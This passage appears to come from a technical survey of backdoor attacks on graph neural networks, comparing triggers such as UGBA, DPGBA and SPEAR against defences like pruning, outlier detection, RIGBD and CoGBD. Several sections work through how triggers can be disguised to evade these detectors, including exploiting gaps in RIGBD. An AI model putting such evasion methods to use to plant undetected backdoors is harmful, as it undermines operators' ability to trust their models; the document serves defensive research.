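Pruning can make a disguised trigger more effective. Against GraphSAGE on Cora, UGBA's ASR rose from 92.7% without a defence to 99.6% with Prune. By the earlier arithmetic, if the target has two leaf neighbours and Prune deletes one, the trigger's weight rises from 0.265 to 0.340, which may explain the increase. A feature trigger should benefit in the same way. In Pan and Chen's tests, Prune raised SPEAR's ASR by two to three percentage points on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv.

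Pan and Chen also repeated the test of UGBA against Prune and found ASRs of 93% to 100%. Their results for GNNGuard, however, were very different from Dai and colleagues'. UGBA's ASR was 0% on Flickr, where Dai and colleagues had reported 99.9%, and 79% on OGB-arxiv instead of 97%. It was 28% on Cora and 20% on Pubmed. One possible reason is that UGBA makes trigger nodes resemble their neighbours only in their raw features. The faster version of GNNGuard that Chen, Yang and colleagues built compares nodes again at each layer, using the vectors from the previous layer, and two nodes with similar features can have quite different vectors after one round of message passing. This doesn't explain why Dai and colleagues' results were so different, so it is uncertain how well UGBA works against GNNGuard.

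The triggers may also have failed to meet the constraint in some experiments. All of a trigger node's links are in E_B^i, so if each had a similarity of at least T, the node's neighbourhood similarity would be at least T too. Pan and Chen's average for UGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv was 0.80, the same as the threshold Dai and colleagues used. On Cora, Pubmed and Flickr it was 0.16, 0.20 and 0.28, far below 0.5. Pan and Chen may have used a lower T, or training may have favoured a stronger attack over a lower penalty. Trigger nodes with no links would also lower the average if they counted as zero.

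### Graphs in which linked nodes differ

In some graphs, legitimate edges mostly join dissimilar nodes. Buyers link to sellers, for instance, and fraudsters may link to ordinary customers more than to each other. Prune always deletes the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity, so its cut-off is lower in these graphs, and a trigger needs only a little similarity to its neighbours to pass. If the operator uses a fixed cut-off instead, Prune may delete most of the graph's edges.

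A trigger can also be too similar to its neighbours. If most clean edges have a similarity near 0.1, an edge at 0.5 will pass Prune but stand out to anyone who plots the distribution. A hinge loss doesn't prevent this, because it sets a minimum similarity but no maximum. Matching the distribution of clean similarities would disguise the trigger better than only exceeding a threshold.

Flickr's low label homophily (0.32) does not make it a test of this case, because its clean nodes have an average neighbourhood similarity of 0.32, compared with 0.18 on Cora. By this measure, Flickr is the easier graph for a similarity check. The accuracy lost to pruning also does not follow label homophily. On unpoisoned graphs, Prune lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on both Cora and Flickr and by 3.3 points on OGB-arxiv, and did not lower it on Pubmed.

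Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs with even lower label homophily, provide some evidence. Chen, Yang and colleagues report the best accuracy on these graphs without an attack, both for similarity-based defences and for a wider group of robust models.

| Graph | Best similarity-based defence | Best robust model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 86.0% | 0.3 |
| Computers | 93.2% | 93.2% | 0 |
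| OGB-arxiv | 70.8% | 71.3% | 0.5 |
| Chameleon | 61.9% | 65.2% | 3.3 |
| Squirrel | 37.3% | 43.9% | 6.6 |

Filtering by similarity seems to do more harm when neighbours usually belong to other classes, perhaps because the model then learns from how a node differs from its neighbours. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only indirect evidence about pruning. The filters still worked as a defence on Chameleon, where the best one kept its accuracy of about 62% under all five attacks without the homophily term, but its accuracy fell to between 37% and 53% when the attacks included the term.

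Prune+LD would be a poor choice for Squirrel. The average node there has 76 neighbours, so if the deleted edges were spread at random, fewer than one in a thousand nodes with that many neighbours would keep their labels.

In a heterogeneous graph, an author and a paper may have entirely different features, in which case the cosine similarity between them is meaningless, however closely they are related. An operator would have to compare each link with others of the same type. *HeteroHBA* proposes a structural defence for such graphs, called CSD, and reports that its own attack remains effective against CSD.

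### Sparse word features

When features record only whether a word is present, the cosine similarity of two documents with n and m words, k of them shared, is k/√(nm). Two Cora papers with the typical 18 words each have a similarity of 0.06 if they share one word and 0.11 if they share two. Prune's cut-off of about 0.1 therefore requires two shared words for such papers. An attacker who knows this can copy two words from the target and choose the other 16 freely, while many genuine citations between papers with different vocabulary would fall below the cut-off.

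UGBA's threshold of 0.5 is stricter, since two 18-word documents would need nine words in common. But an attacker can get around this by making the trigger longer. If it contains all 18 of the target's words, it can have another 54 words of any kind and still reach

√(18/72) = 0.5.

That is enough room for 50 features, the number Chen, Peng and colleagues' neighbouring backdoor used to fool most nodes on Cora. The copied words would support the target's true class and so weaken the attack. A 72-word document would also be unusually long, though the similarity test does not check length.

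At the other extreme, the cosine similarity between a user with an empty profile and any other user is undefined. An operator has to either delete all of that user's links or exempt them from the test, and exempting them would make the user an easy target.

### Targets whose neighbours disagree

When a target's friends differ from one another, the attacker has more ways to make a trigger node look ordinary. In the example with four interests, a trigger node that copies any one friend has the same edge similarity as the honest friends, so the attacker can copy whichever friend is most typical of the target class.

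Neighbourhood similarity is more useful to the defender here. When the trigger with the fifth interest joined the four different friends, this measure fell from 1 to 0.89. If all four friends had matched the account exactly, with feature vectors of the same length as before, it would have fallen only to 0.97. The feature vectors of similar neighbours add up to a long vector, so adding a single trigger barely changes its direction. The measure is still hard for the defender to rely on, because a node with varied friends may have a low neighbourhood similarity without any trigger.

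The constraint is tightest when one trigger node links to several nodes with nothing in common. If the features of k nodes are all at right angles to each other, no vector can have a cosine similarity above 1/√k with all of them. A trigger node can therefore have at most four such neighbours when T = 0.5, and only one when T = 0.8. This makes it harder to reuse a fake account for many targets, or to strengthen a trigger by also linking it to the target's friends. A low threshold removes most of this protection. Chen, Yang and colleagues allowed each injected node 20 links on Cora, which gives a limit of 0.22, still above their default threshold of 0.1 for similarity-based defences.

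## Keeping trigger features within the data distribution

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. If an attacker multiplies the target's features by 50 and gives the result to a trigger node, the two nodes have a cosine similarity of 1, and Prune would keep the link at any threshold, even though no real node has features that large. A message-passing layer adds features up without any check on their size.

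### What a longer vector buys

In the earlier example, the target v has two leaf neighbours. Once the attacker links a trigger node to v, the features of the real nodes, including v, have a total weight of 0.97 at v, and the trigger's features have a weight of 0.265. If ordinary feature vectors have length 1 and the trigger's has length 50, the trigger contributes 13.3 to the sum, while the real nodes together contribute at most 0.97.

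Trigger features that are an exact multiple of v's would help the attacker little, because they mostly repeat the evidence for v's true class. But UGBA's similarity loss, with a threshold of 0.5, lets the attacker choose the direction of a component up to 87% as long as the whole trigger vector. That component adds 0.23 at v if the trigger has ordinary length, and 11.5 if it has length 50.

The model also learns a trigger with a longer feature vector faster. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the trigger's features, and these changes are multiplied by the same features when computing the scores, so the gain per step grows with the square of the vector's length. In the earlier example with a single feature f, the first step raised the target class's margin by 0.95, and the trigger needed three steps to overcome a deficit of 2.08. If f were 2 instead of 1, the first step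 would raise the margin by 3.8, enough to overcome the deficit.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues found that trigger generators take this shortcut. GTA puts no limit on its trigger features, and UGBA limits only their direction, so they can still be large. When the researchers projected Pubmed's features onto two dimensions, the triggers of both attacks lay far from the clean nodes.

Attackers cannot always gain an advantage from unusually large feature values. A word indicator can only be 0 or 1, and an operator who rescales every feature vector to the same length before training would remove the advantage without having to detect the trigger.

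### Removing what an autoencoder reconstructs badly

Zhang, Dai and colleagues' defence, outlier detection (OD), uses DOMINANT, an autoencoder for graphs. DOMINANT compresses each node into a short vector and tries to rebuild the node's features and links from it. If x_v holds the features of node v, a_v is its row of the adjacency matrix, and x̂_v and â_v are the rebuilt versions, the node's anomaly score is

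(1 − λ) ‖a_v − â_v‖ + λ ‖x_v − x̂_v‖,

where λ sets the balance between links and features. Most of the training data is clean, so the autoencoder should become good at rebuilding common patterns and stay bad at rebuilding rare ones. Unlike cosine similarity, this score depends on length. If the autoencoder returns a vector of length 1 for a node whose features have length 50, the feature error is at least 49.

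Zhang, Dai and colleagues poisoned 40 Pubmed nodes, trained DOMINANT on the poisoned graph and removed the 3% of nodes with the highest anomaly scores. GTA's attack success rate (ASR) against a GCN fell from 87% to 0%, and UGBA's fell from 92% to 0%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The two versions of SBA, whose trigger features imitate real ones, passed the filter but had ASRs of only about 30% with or without it.

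The filter removed 3% of the training graph, or about 480 nodes. With three trigger nodes for each poisoned node, there were at most 120 triggers, so at least three-quarters of the removed nodes were genuine. Removing them did little harm to accuracy on Pubmed, but a social network could hardly suspend 3% of its users on this evidence.

An ASR of exactly 0% is also suspicious, because even a clean model puts a few nodes in the target class by mistake. In *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, a defence that found every GTA trigger on Pubmed still left an ASR of 3.8%. Zhang, Dai and colleagues probably count an attack as failed whenever the filter removes its trigger.

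### Why ordinary triggers are harder to learn

To pass this filter, an attacker has to give up large feature values, and with them the faster learning. Ordinary features also occur near clean nodes, which counteract the trigger during training. In the example with feature f, no clean node had a neighbour with f, so nothing counteracted the trigger. Suppose instead that ten correctly labelled nodes, five from class 1 and five from class 2, have such a neighbour, and that the model classifies them with the same confidence as it first gives the poisoned nodes. On the first step, they reduce the trigger's gain by only a ninth. But as f's weight for the target class grows, the model becomes less confident about these ten nodes, and they counteract the trigger more strongly. The model then has to learn a combination of features that separates the triggers from the ordinary neighbours, which is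 harder than detecting a single extreme value.

### How DPGBA builds its triggers

DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack) is Zhang, Dai and colleagues' attempt to make triggers that are both ordinary and effective. It uses the same kind of generator as UGBA but trains it against a detector whose task is to tell triggers from real nodes. If f_d is the probability the detector gives that its input is real, the two compete over

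L_D = Σ_{v in V_s} log f_d(v) + Σ_g log(1 − f_d(g)),

where V_s is a set of real nodes and g runs over the generated triggers. The detector adjusts its weights to raise L_D, and the generator adjusts its own to lower it. This is the scheme of a generative adversarial network, a method best known for producing realistic images.

The attacker excludes unusual nodes from V_s. Every benchmark graph has some natural outliers, and a detector trained to classify them as real will also accept triggers that imitate them. Those triggers would then pass the attacker's detector but fail the operator's. The attacker therefore runs DOMINANT on the clean graph first and keeps only nodes whose reconstruction error is below a limit. The limit is one standard deviation above the mean on Cora and 0.01 standard deviations above it on the other graphs. The main text of the paper describes a band around the mean,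 but there is no lower limit, so V_s also contains nodes with unusually low reconstruction error.

With the detector alone, the triggers were less effective than GTA's and UGBA's, so DPGBA adds a loss that makes them easier to learn. Let z_v be the vector that the surrogate model computes for node v just before the softmax, and z̃_v the same vector once v has a trigger. The loss is

L_E = −Σ_i Σ_j cos(z̃_i, z̃_j) − Σ_i Σ_{j in V_t} log[cos(z̃_i, z_j) / (cos(z̃_i, z_j) + Σ_k cos(z̃_i, z_k))],

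where i and j in the first sum run over triggered nodes, V_t is the set of labelled nodes in the target class, and k runs over labelled nodes in all other classes. The first sum rewards triggers that give different targets similar vectors. That can happen only if the trigger outweighs each target's own features, which is what makes the trigger stand out as the common factor during training. The second sum pulls these vectors towards the target class and away from the others. (As printed, the formula can fail, because a cosine may be negative and a negative number has no logarithm. Losses of this kind normally exponentiate the cosines first, and the code may do so too.)

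DPGBA also gives more weight to targets that resist the attack. If p_i is the probability that the surrogate assigns triggered node i to the target class, the main attack loss is

L_T = Σ_i exp(−p_i) · ℓ(f_s(ṽ_i), y_t),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, f_s the surrogate and ṽ_i the triggered node. Cross-entropy already favours hard targets. A node with p = 0.1 pulls nine times as hard on the target class's score as one with p = 0.9, and the extra weight raises that ratio to about 20.

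The generator minimises L_T + αL_D + βL_E, where α sets the weight on ordinariness and β the weight on ease of learning. Training alternates as in UGBA's bi-level scheme, with one surrogate step and 20 detector steps before each generator step. The attacker picks the poisoned nodes at random.

Comparing every pair of nodes in L_E is slow. Ding and colleagues measured 392 seconds of training on Pubmed, about 50 times as long as SPEAR took. On the two largest graphs, Zhang, Dai and colleagues sample 4,096 nodes in each round. With this sampling, training on OGB-arxiv took 61 seconds on their hardware.

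### Results and ablations

Zhang, Dai and colleagues tested the attacks on four graphs and averaged the results over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. They used outlier detection to remove nodes from both the training and test graphs, with the same cut-off for each.

| Graph | UGBA, no defence | UGBA, OD | DPGBA, no defence | DPGBA, OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 95.1% | 0% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Pubmed | 92.5% | 0% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
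| Flickr | 94.9% | 0% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 98.2% | 0% | 95.1% | 92.4% |

GTA also fell to 0% on every graph. DPGBA's clean accuracy stayed within half a point of an unpoisoned model's. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, DPGBA's triggers had reconstruction errors close to the average for clean nodes.

The attacker had used DOMINANT to choose the typical nodes, so using it as the detector made this test unfair. Zhang, Dai and colleagues also tried five other outlier detectors against a GCN victim, and DPGBA's ASR never fell below 90%. But most of these detectors, like DOMINANT, work by reconstruction, so they are not very independent of it.

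In ablations on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, removing the detector made little difference to the attack on an undefended model, but outlier detection then eliminated almost all the triggers. Removing L_E lowered the ASR with and without the defence. In a separate test on Flickr, disguising the triggers more strongly by raising α weakened the attack on an undefended GCN, while raising β strengthened it. The triggers passed outlier detection only when α was at least 1 and β was close to α.

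These tests support the detector and L_E as a whole. None replaces the typical nodes with all nodes, drops the extra weight on hard targets, or separates the two halves of L_E, so how much each of these contributes is unknown.

### Filtering only the training graph

Other teams had much less success with outlier detection against GTA and UGBA. The table shows the ASRs that remained.

| Source | Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
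|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | GTA | 44% | 85% | – | 0% |
| *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* | GTA | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0.4% |
| *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* | GTA | 98% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Ding and colleagues | UGBA | 0% | 21% | – | 10% |
| *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* | UGBA | 100% | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* | UGBA | 57% | 52% | 0% | 2% |

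*Boosting* and *Trapping* filtered only the training graph, which probably explains much of the difference. In *Boosting*, outlier detection found every GTA trigger attached to a poisoned node on Cora and Pubmed, so the model trained on the false labels but not on the triggers. The attack still worked on nearly every target. GTA therefore seems to succeed on these two graphs largely through evasion, with trigger features extreme enough to change the predictions of a model that has not learned the trigger. On Flickr, the attack failed once the filter had removed the triggers from training, so it seems to depend on poisoning there.

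An operator who uses outlier detection should therefore keep it running after training. This would not have helped much against DPGBA. The filter in *Boosting* found no DPGBA triggers in any of six training graphs.

SPEAR, which adds no nodes, also did well against outlier detection. In Ding and colleagues' tests, its ASRs were 96% on Cora, 92% on Pubmed and 89% on OGB-arxiv. SPEAR's design does not explicitly consider the data distribution, but it changes only a few features of a real node.

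### Typical of the graph but unlike the neighbour

Suppose the attacker copies a real cycling enthusiast's profile onto a fake account and links that account to someone who posts only about cooking. The copied profile is ordinary because a real user wrote it. But the two accounts share no interests, so their cosine similarity is 0 and Prune deletes the link.

DPGBA has this weakness. As the formula for L_D is written, the detector's input includes the trigger's own features and internal links but not the edge to the target, so the loss doesn't encourage a trigger to resemble the node it will join. The table shows DPGBA's ASR when the operator prunes dissimilar edges.

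| Source | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 17% | 64% | – | 0% |
| *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* | 20% | 47% | 94% | 11% |
| *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* | 92% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

*Trapping* again applied the defence only during training, while *Boosting* also pruned edges during testing. When pruning continues after training, DPGBA largely fails on Cora and OGB-arxiv and loses a third to a half of its success on Pubmed. Flickr is an exception. The reason is unclear, but DPGBA's triggers there may lie close to the centre of the data, where a vector is fairly similar to almost every other. UGBA fails against outlier detection in Zhang, Dai and colleagues' tests, but kept an ASR of 91% to 97% against Prune in tests by Ding and colleagues.

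Zhang, Dai and colleagues report ASRs of 89% to 95% for DPGBA against Prune, but they added UGBA's similarity loss to the attack for that test. The outlier-detection figures printed beside those results are identical to those for DPGBA without the added loss. The results therefore do not show that the same triggers evaded both Prune and outlier detection.

### What "in-distribution" can mean for a node

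Whether a node is typical is less clear than whether a photograph is, because each photograph in a dataset is a separate item. A node has features, neighbours and a position in the graph, and it can be typical in some of these respects and unusual in others.

The weakest requirement is that the node's features are plausible on their own, meaning that a node with this profile could exist somewhere in the graph. SBA-Samp fully meets this requirement by copying real profiles. A stricter requirement is that the features are plausible given the node's neighbours, which the cycling enthusiast fails. A third is that the features and structure are plausible together. For example, an account with an empty profile is ordinary, and perhaps so is one with 500 friends, but an account with both is odd.

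Detectors test different versions of this.

| Detector | What it examines | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional plot of features | Features alone | Nodes far from the rest |
| Prune, GNNGuard | Features given a neighbour's | Links between dissimilar nodes |
| DOMINANT | Features with structure | Nodes that are hard to rebuild |
| Masked autoencoder | Features given the neighbours' | Nodes that are too easy to predict |
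| SimGuard | Features of many nodes at once, with their degrees | Groups of near-identical nodes |

DOMINANT comes closest to testing features and structure together, but its input includes the node's own features, so it can reconstruct ordinary features fairly well even when the node's neighbours are nothing like it. This is probably why it misses DPGBA triggers that Prune removes.

The masked autoencoder from *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* closes this gap by hiding a node's features and predicting them from its surroundings. DPGBA's triggers were unusually easy to predict, the opposite of what DOMINANT looks for. DPGBA tends to link its three trigger nodes to one another, so if they are nearly alike, each can be predicted from the other two. A defence based on this signal alone cut DPGBA's ASR to under 4% on all four graphs. It was much weaker when only one trigger node was connected to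 the target, and GTA still had an ASR of 96% on OGB-arxiv.

L_D scores triggers one at a time, so a generator can satisfy it by repeating one plausible set of features, even if the resulting collection of nodes is not typical of the data. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* found that nearly all of DPGBA's triggers on Cora had practically the same features. The first half of L_E may encourage this, since identical triggers easily give many targets similar vectors, but GTA's triggers also became nearly identical without it. On Pubmed, the structure was uniform too, and every DPGBA trigger node attached to a poisoned node had exactly three links, as it would in a triangle with one corner joined to the target.

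SimGuard, the defence that *Boosting* proposes, looks for this repetition. It groups nodes with nearly identical features and flags any group whose members all have the same degree, then uses a second score to catch triggers that are similar but not identical. It found every DPGBA trigger attached to a poisoned node in all six training graphs, and at least 95% of the nodes it flagged were triggers. To match the distribution in this sense, a generator would have to reproduce the variety of real nodes as well as their average characteristics. CP-GBA, the attack in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, is a step towards this because it aims for diverse triggers with an in-distribution structure.

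## Whether an effective trigger can pass every test

UGBA usually gets past Prune but not outlier detection, while DPGBA usually gets past outlier detection but not Prune. Several researchers argue that no effective trigger could pass every test. To change a label, a trigger has to move the target's vector towards the target class, as Pan and Chen's condition (w_t − w̄) · Δh_v > 0 requires. If every successful trigger causes such a shift, a defender who examines the vectors in the right way should be able to detect it.

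A defender can see the shift only by comparing the node's prediction with and without the trigger, but doesn't know what to remove. Ordinary neighbours and words also change predictions, because the model uses them as evidence. The defender therefore needs a sign that distinguishes a trigger's effect from that of normal evidence.

### Dropping edges at random

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, look for triggers by removing edges. A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so cutting the edge between a trigger and a poisoned node should change the prediction a lot. Few clean nodes should depend so heavily on one neighbour. They tested this on OGB-arxiv with 565 DPGBA triggers, removing each node's neighbours one at a time. Cutting trigger edges changed predictions far more than cutting clean edges.

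This simple test fails when two edges join the trigger to the node, because either edge can keep the backdoor active alone. In that case, cutting a trigger edge usually had no more effect than cutting a clean one. The defence they propose, RIGBD, instead drops every edge with probability β, repeats this K times, and gives each labelled node v the score

s(v) = Σ_k KL(p_v, p_v^k).

Here p_v is the model's prediction on the full graph, p_v^k is its prediction on the k-th thinned graph, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two probability distributions differ. If a trigger has two edges, a run removes both with probability β². With β = 0.5 and 20 runs, the probability that at least one run removes both is 99.7%. The probability of removing all the trigger's edges in at least one run falls to 93% for three edges and 2% for ten, so a trigger with many links to its target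 could still go undetected.

RIGBD treats the nodes with the highest scores as poisoned, infers the target class from their labels, and trains a new model to be less confident in that class on those nodes. Deleting the triggers from the training graph would not be enough. When Zhang and colleagues did this with DPGBA's triggers, trained a GCN on what remained, and then attached triggers to test nodes, the ASR was 34.7% on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 14.3% and 2.5% for picking a class at random. On a poisoned model, DPGBA's ASR is above 90% on both graphs, so poisoning accounts for most of its success, especially on OGB-arxiv. Poisoning works by making the model unusually sensitive to the trigger, and RIGBD measures that sensitivity.

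The test runs leave out self-loops because, with them, dropping a clean node's edges would give more weight to its own features, and that alone would shift its prediction. Zhang and colleagues prove that without self-loops, the expected output of one layer for a clean node stays the same when edges are dropped. Individual runs still vary around that expectation, most widely for nodes with few neighbours.

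Without self-loops, features cannot stay at a node for a step, so in a two-layer network the formula as printed counts only walks of exactly two steps. If a trigger is a single node linked only to v, no such walk joins them, and the trigger's features have no weight at v during the test. In the earlier example of a two-node chain, the first node's weight falls from 0.168 to 0, while the second's stays at 0.118. RIGBD also cancels the edge drop for any node that would lose all its neighbours, so it never tests a poisoned node without its trigger if the trigger is its only neighbour. An attacker could exploit both gaps by attaching one-node triggers to isolated nodes.

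In Pan and Chen's tests, RIGBD kept the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA below 15% on all four benchmark graphs, but SPEAR still succeeded on 62% of targets on Cora and at least 90% on the other three. SPEAR changes only node features, so there is no trigger edge for RIGBD to drop. When Pan and Chen removed edges one at a time around SPEAR's poisoned nodes, the predictions changed about as much as they did for clean nodes.

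### A theorem about matching the neighbourhood

Pan and Chen therefore look for a trace that both kinds of trigger would leave. According to their theorem, in any effective graph backdoor attack, poisoned nodes have lower feature-based homophily on average than clean nodes, meaning that their features are less similar to those of their neighbours.

The proof measures the match by x_v · m_v, where m_v is the average of the neighbours' features. (The experiments use cosine similarity.) Let g_v = w_t − w̄, the direction that lowers the target-class loss fastest. A feature trigger leaves m_v alone and changes x_v by

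Δx_v = λ g_v + r_v,

where λ is positive and r_v is at right angles to g_v. The match then changes by λ g_v · m_v + r_v · m_v. An injected trigger leaves x_v alone and changes m_v.

To conclude that the match gets worse, the proof needs several assumptions:

- Clean nodes match their neighbours at least as well as the average node in the whole graph.
- The direction g_v points away from the neighbours' features on average.
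- The remaining part of a feature trigger, r_v, does not improve the match on average.
- An injected trigger lowers the match on average.
- Before the attack, the nodes that the attacker poisons match their neighbours no better than other nodes do. (The proof uses this without stating it.)

The first assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. Under a feature attack, every node is either clean or poisoned, so if the clean nodes' average is at or above the overall average, the poisoned nodes' average must be at or below it. For injected triggers, the fourth assumption is the main claim the theorem was supposed to prove. The second assumption is reasonable when neighbours mostly support a node's true class.

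Pan and Chen defend the third assumption by arguing that an attacker who puts effectiveness first has no incentive to choose r_v to improve the match. But an attacker who also wants to evade this test does have that incentive. Suppose there are two classes and three features, and only the first feature affects the classification, with higher values favouring the target class. Node v has features (−1, 2, 2), and its neighbours average (−1, 3, 0), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.74. Raising v's first feature by 3 lowers the similarity to 0.37. If the attacker also raises the second feature by 4, the similarity becomes 0.76, higher than before the attack, and this second change doesn't affect the prediction.

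That disguise more than doubles the length of v's feature vector, which outlier detection might flag. The attacker could instead replace v's features with (1, 2.8, 0). This vector has almost the original length and a similarity of 0.79, and it still moves v two units towards the target class.

An injected node can match the neighbourhood even more easily, because it improves v's match with its neighbours whenever it is more similar to v than the existing neighbours are on average. Suppose all feature vectors have length 1 and v has three neighbours with an average similarity of 0.18, the figure for clean nodes on Cora. Adding a trigger node at UGBA's threshold of 0.5 raises the average to 0.26. As the earlier calculation showed, that node can still have a component of length 0.87 orthogonal to v. The theorem therefore does not cover every effective attack, only those in which the attacker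 makes no effort to match the neighbourhood.

### What the measurements show

The existing attacks fit the theorem's conclusion. The table gives the average cosine similarity between nodes and their neighbourhoods in Pan and Chen's tests.

| Nodes | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.320 | 0.81–0.83 |
| Poisoned by GTA | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.227 | 0.58 |
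| Poisoned by UGBA | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.265 | 0.71 |
| Poisoned by DPGBA | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.272 | 0.53 |
| Poisoned by SPEAR | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.310 | 0.085 |

SPEAR has both the largest and the smallest gap between poisoned and clean nodes. On OGB-arxiv, its poisoned nodes averaged 0.085 against 0.814 for clean nodes. On Flickr, the averages were 0.310 and 0.320, a difference too small to identify individual poisoned nodes. Part of each gap may have existed before the attack, since SPEAR poisons nodes that are hard for a GCN to classify, and such nodes may match their neighbours poorly even without a trigger.

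The OGB-arxiv figure also indicates how much SPEAR changes a node. SPEAR can alter only five of the 128 features there. If the change is at right angles to the neighbourhood's features, the node's feature vector must become more than nine times as long for the similarity to fall from 0.814 to 0.085. A change directly against the neighbourhood's features could be smaller, but it would still have to be large because it is limited to five features. Large changes are to be expected if SPEAR's code contains the sign error in its similarity loss, since the error would make the loss reward them.

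### CoGBD

Pan and Chen built a defence, CoGBD, on the idea of local consistency. It trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph. A GCN compresses each node together with its surroundings, and two decoders then rebuild the node's own features, as x̂_v, and the combined features of its neighbours, as m̂_v. The node's error is

e_v = ‖x_v − x̂_v‖² + α‖m_v − m̂_v‖² + β‖x_v − m̂_v‖²,

where m_v now stands for the neighbours' combined features, and α and β set the weights of the second and third terms. The third term, which compares the node with its rebuilt neighbourhood, corresponds to homophily.

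CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It treats unlabelled ones as trigger nodes and cuts their edges. It treats labelled ones as poisoned and trains the final model to move away from their labels, with a strength that depends on the error. (As printed, the formula for this strength has a minus sign that would make the nodes with the largest errors count as the least suspicious.)

The table shows the ASRs in Pan and Chen's tests, all with a GCN as the victim.

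| Attack | Graph | No defence | Prune | OD | RIGBD | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Cora | 100% | 21% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| | Pubmed | 97% | 22% | 40% | 2% | 1% |
| | Flickr | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | OGB-arxiv | 93% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UGBA | Cora | 100% | 97% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| | Pubmed | 100% | 100% | 23% | 12% | 1% |
| | Flickr | 99% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | OGB-arxiv | 99% | 93% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
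| DPGBA | Cora | 97% | 21% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| | Pubmed | 99% | 41% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| | Flickr | 100% | 92% | 99% | 10% | 0% |
| | OGB-arxiv | 97% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| SPEAR | Cora | 97% | 100% | 99% | 62% | 0% |
| | Pubmed | 93% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 7% |
| | Flickr | 100% | 96% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| | OGB-arxiv | 97% | 99% | 73% | 97% | 0% |

CoGBD is the only one of these defences that stops all four attacks. Its clean accuracy was at most one point below that of the undefended model. However, it also flags many clean nodes. On OGB-arxiv it flags about 4,000 nodes, but SPEAR poisons only 565, so at least six in seven of the flagged nodes are clean.

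Some of the detection figures cannot be right as described. On Pubmed, Pan and Chen report finding all of GTA's trigger nodes and 76% of its poisoned nodes. With 160 poisoned nodes and three trigger nodes for each, they would have had to flag about 600 nodes, but 3% of the training graph is fewer than 490. They must have flagged more than 3% there or used fewer triggers.

CoGBD also seems to detect SPEAR without relying on homophily. Pan and Chen removed the third term from the error and repeated the OGB-arxiv test. The ASR rose to 23% for GTA, 54% for UGBA and 79% for DPGBA, but stayed at 0% for SPEAR. When they removed either of the other terms instead, SPEAR's ASR stayed below 1%. CoGBD still found all of SPEAR's nodes on Flickr, where they match their neighbours almost as well as clean nodes do. SPEAR's nodes are probably just hard for the autoencoder to rebuild.

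### Surviving a defence without passing its test

Outlier detection also looks for nodes that are hard to reconstruct, yet SPEAR kept an ASR of 73% to 99% against it. This may be because outlier detection, as Pan and Chen describe it, removes the edges of any node it finds suspicious. Removing the edges disconnects an injected trigger, but it leaves a feature trigger in place with more weight than before, as Prune does. On OGB-arxiv, where SPEAR's poisoned nodes look nothing like their neighbours, Prune probably deletes many of their edges.

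SPEAR's high ASRs therefore do not show that its triggers are unnoticeable. A defender could respond to the same alarms by discarding labels, as Prune+LD does, which would remove many of SPEAR's false labels on OGB-arxiv. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Pan and Chen report testing SPEAR against Prune+LD.

General-purpose robust networks give mixed results against SPEAR. RobustGCN represents each node by a normal distribution instead of a single vector and gives less weight to nodes with high variance. In Ding and colleagues' tests on OGB-arxiv, SPEAR's ASR was 96% against RobustGCN and 98% against GNNGuard. Pan and Chen found much the same on that graph. SPEAR's ASR stayed above 90% on every graph with RobustGCN, but with GNNGuard it fell to 53% on Cora, 70% on Pubmed and 45% on Flickr. The drop with GNNGuard is hard to explain, because reducing the neighbours' weight should help a feature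 trigger.

The two papers report ASRs and clean accuracies for GTA, UGBA and SPEAR on OGB-arxiv that are identical to two decimal places. Separate experiments would almost never produce this match, so the papers' agreement on RobustGCN is not independent confirmation.

### Strong influence or strong correlation

In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, the attacker must choose between trigger nodes with strong individual influence and several nodes that work in combination. The paper's defence, PRAETORIAN, looks for both.

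To separate the two, let Δ(S) be the change in v's class scores when only the trigger nodes in the set S are present. The part of this change that no smaller set explains is

Φ(S) = Δ(S) − Σ_R Φ(R),

where R runs over all smaller non-empty sets within S. These quantities are called Harsanyi dividends and come from game theory. External influence (EI) is the sum of Φ over single nodes, and internal correlation (IC) is the sum over all larger sets. Together they make up the trigger's whole effect. Suppose one trigger node alone raises the target class's score by 0.2, another alone raises it by 0.1, and the two together raise it by 1.5. EI is then 0.3 and IC is 1.2.

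The paper assumes that an effective trigger changes the scores by at least some amount Θ. EI or IC must then be at least Θ/2, because two vectors shorter than that cannot add up to one of length Θ. This is correct, but it would hold for any division of the effect into two parts. The assumption is reasonable for most targets, though a node near the boundary between classes needs only a small change in its scores to switch class.

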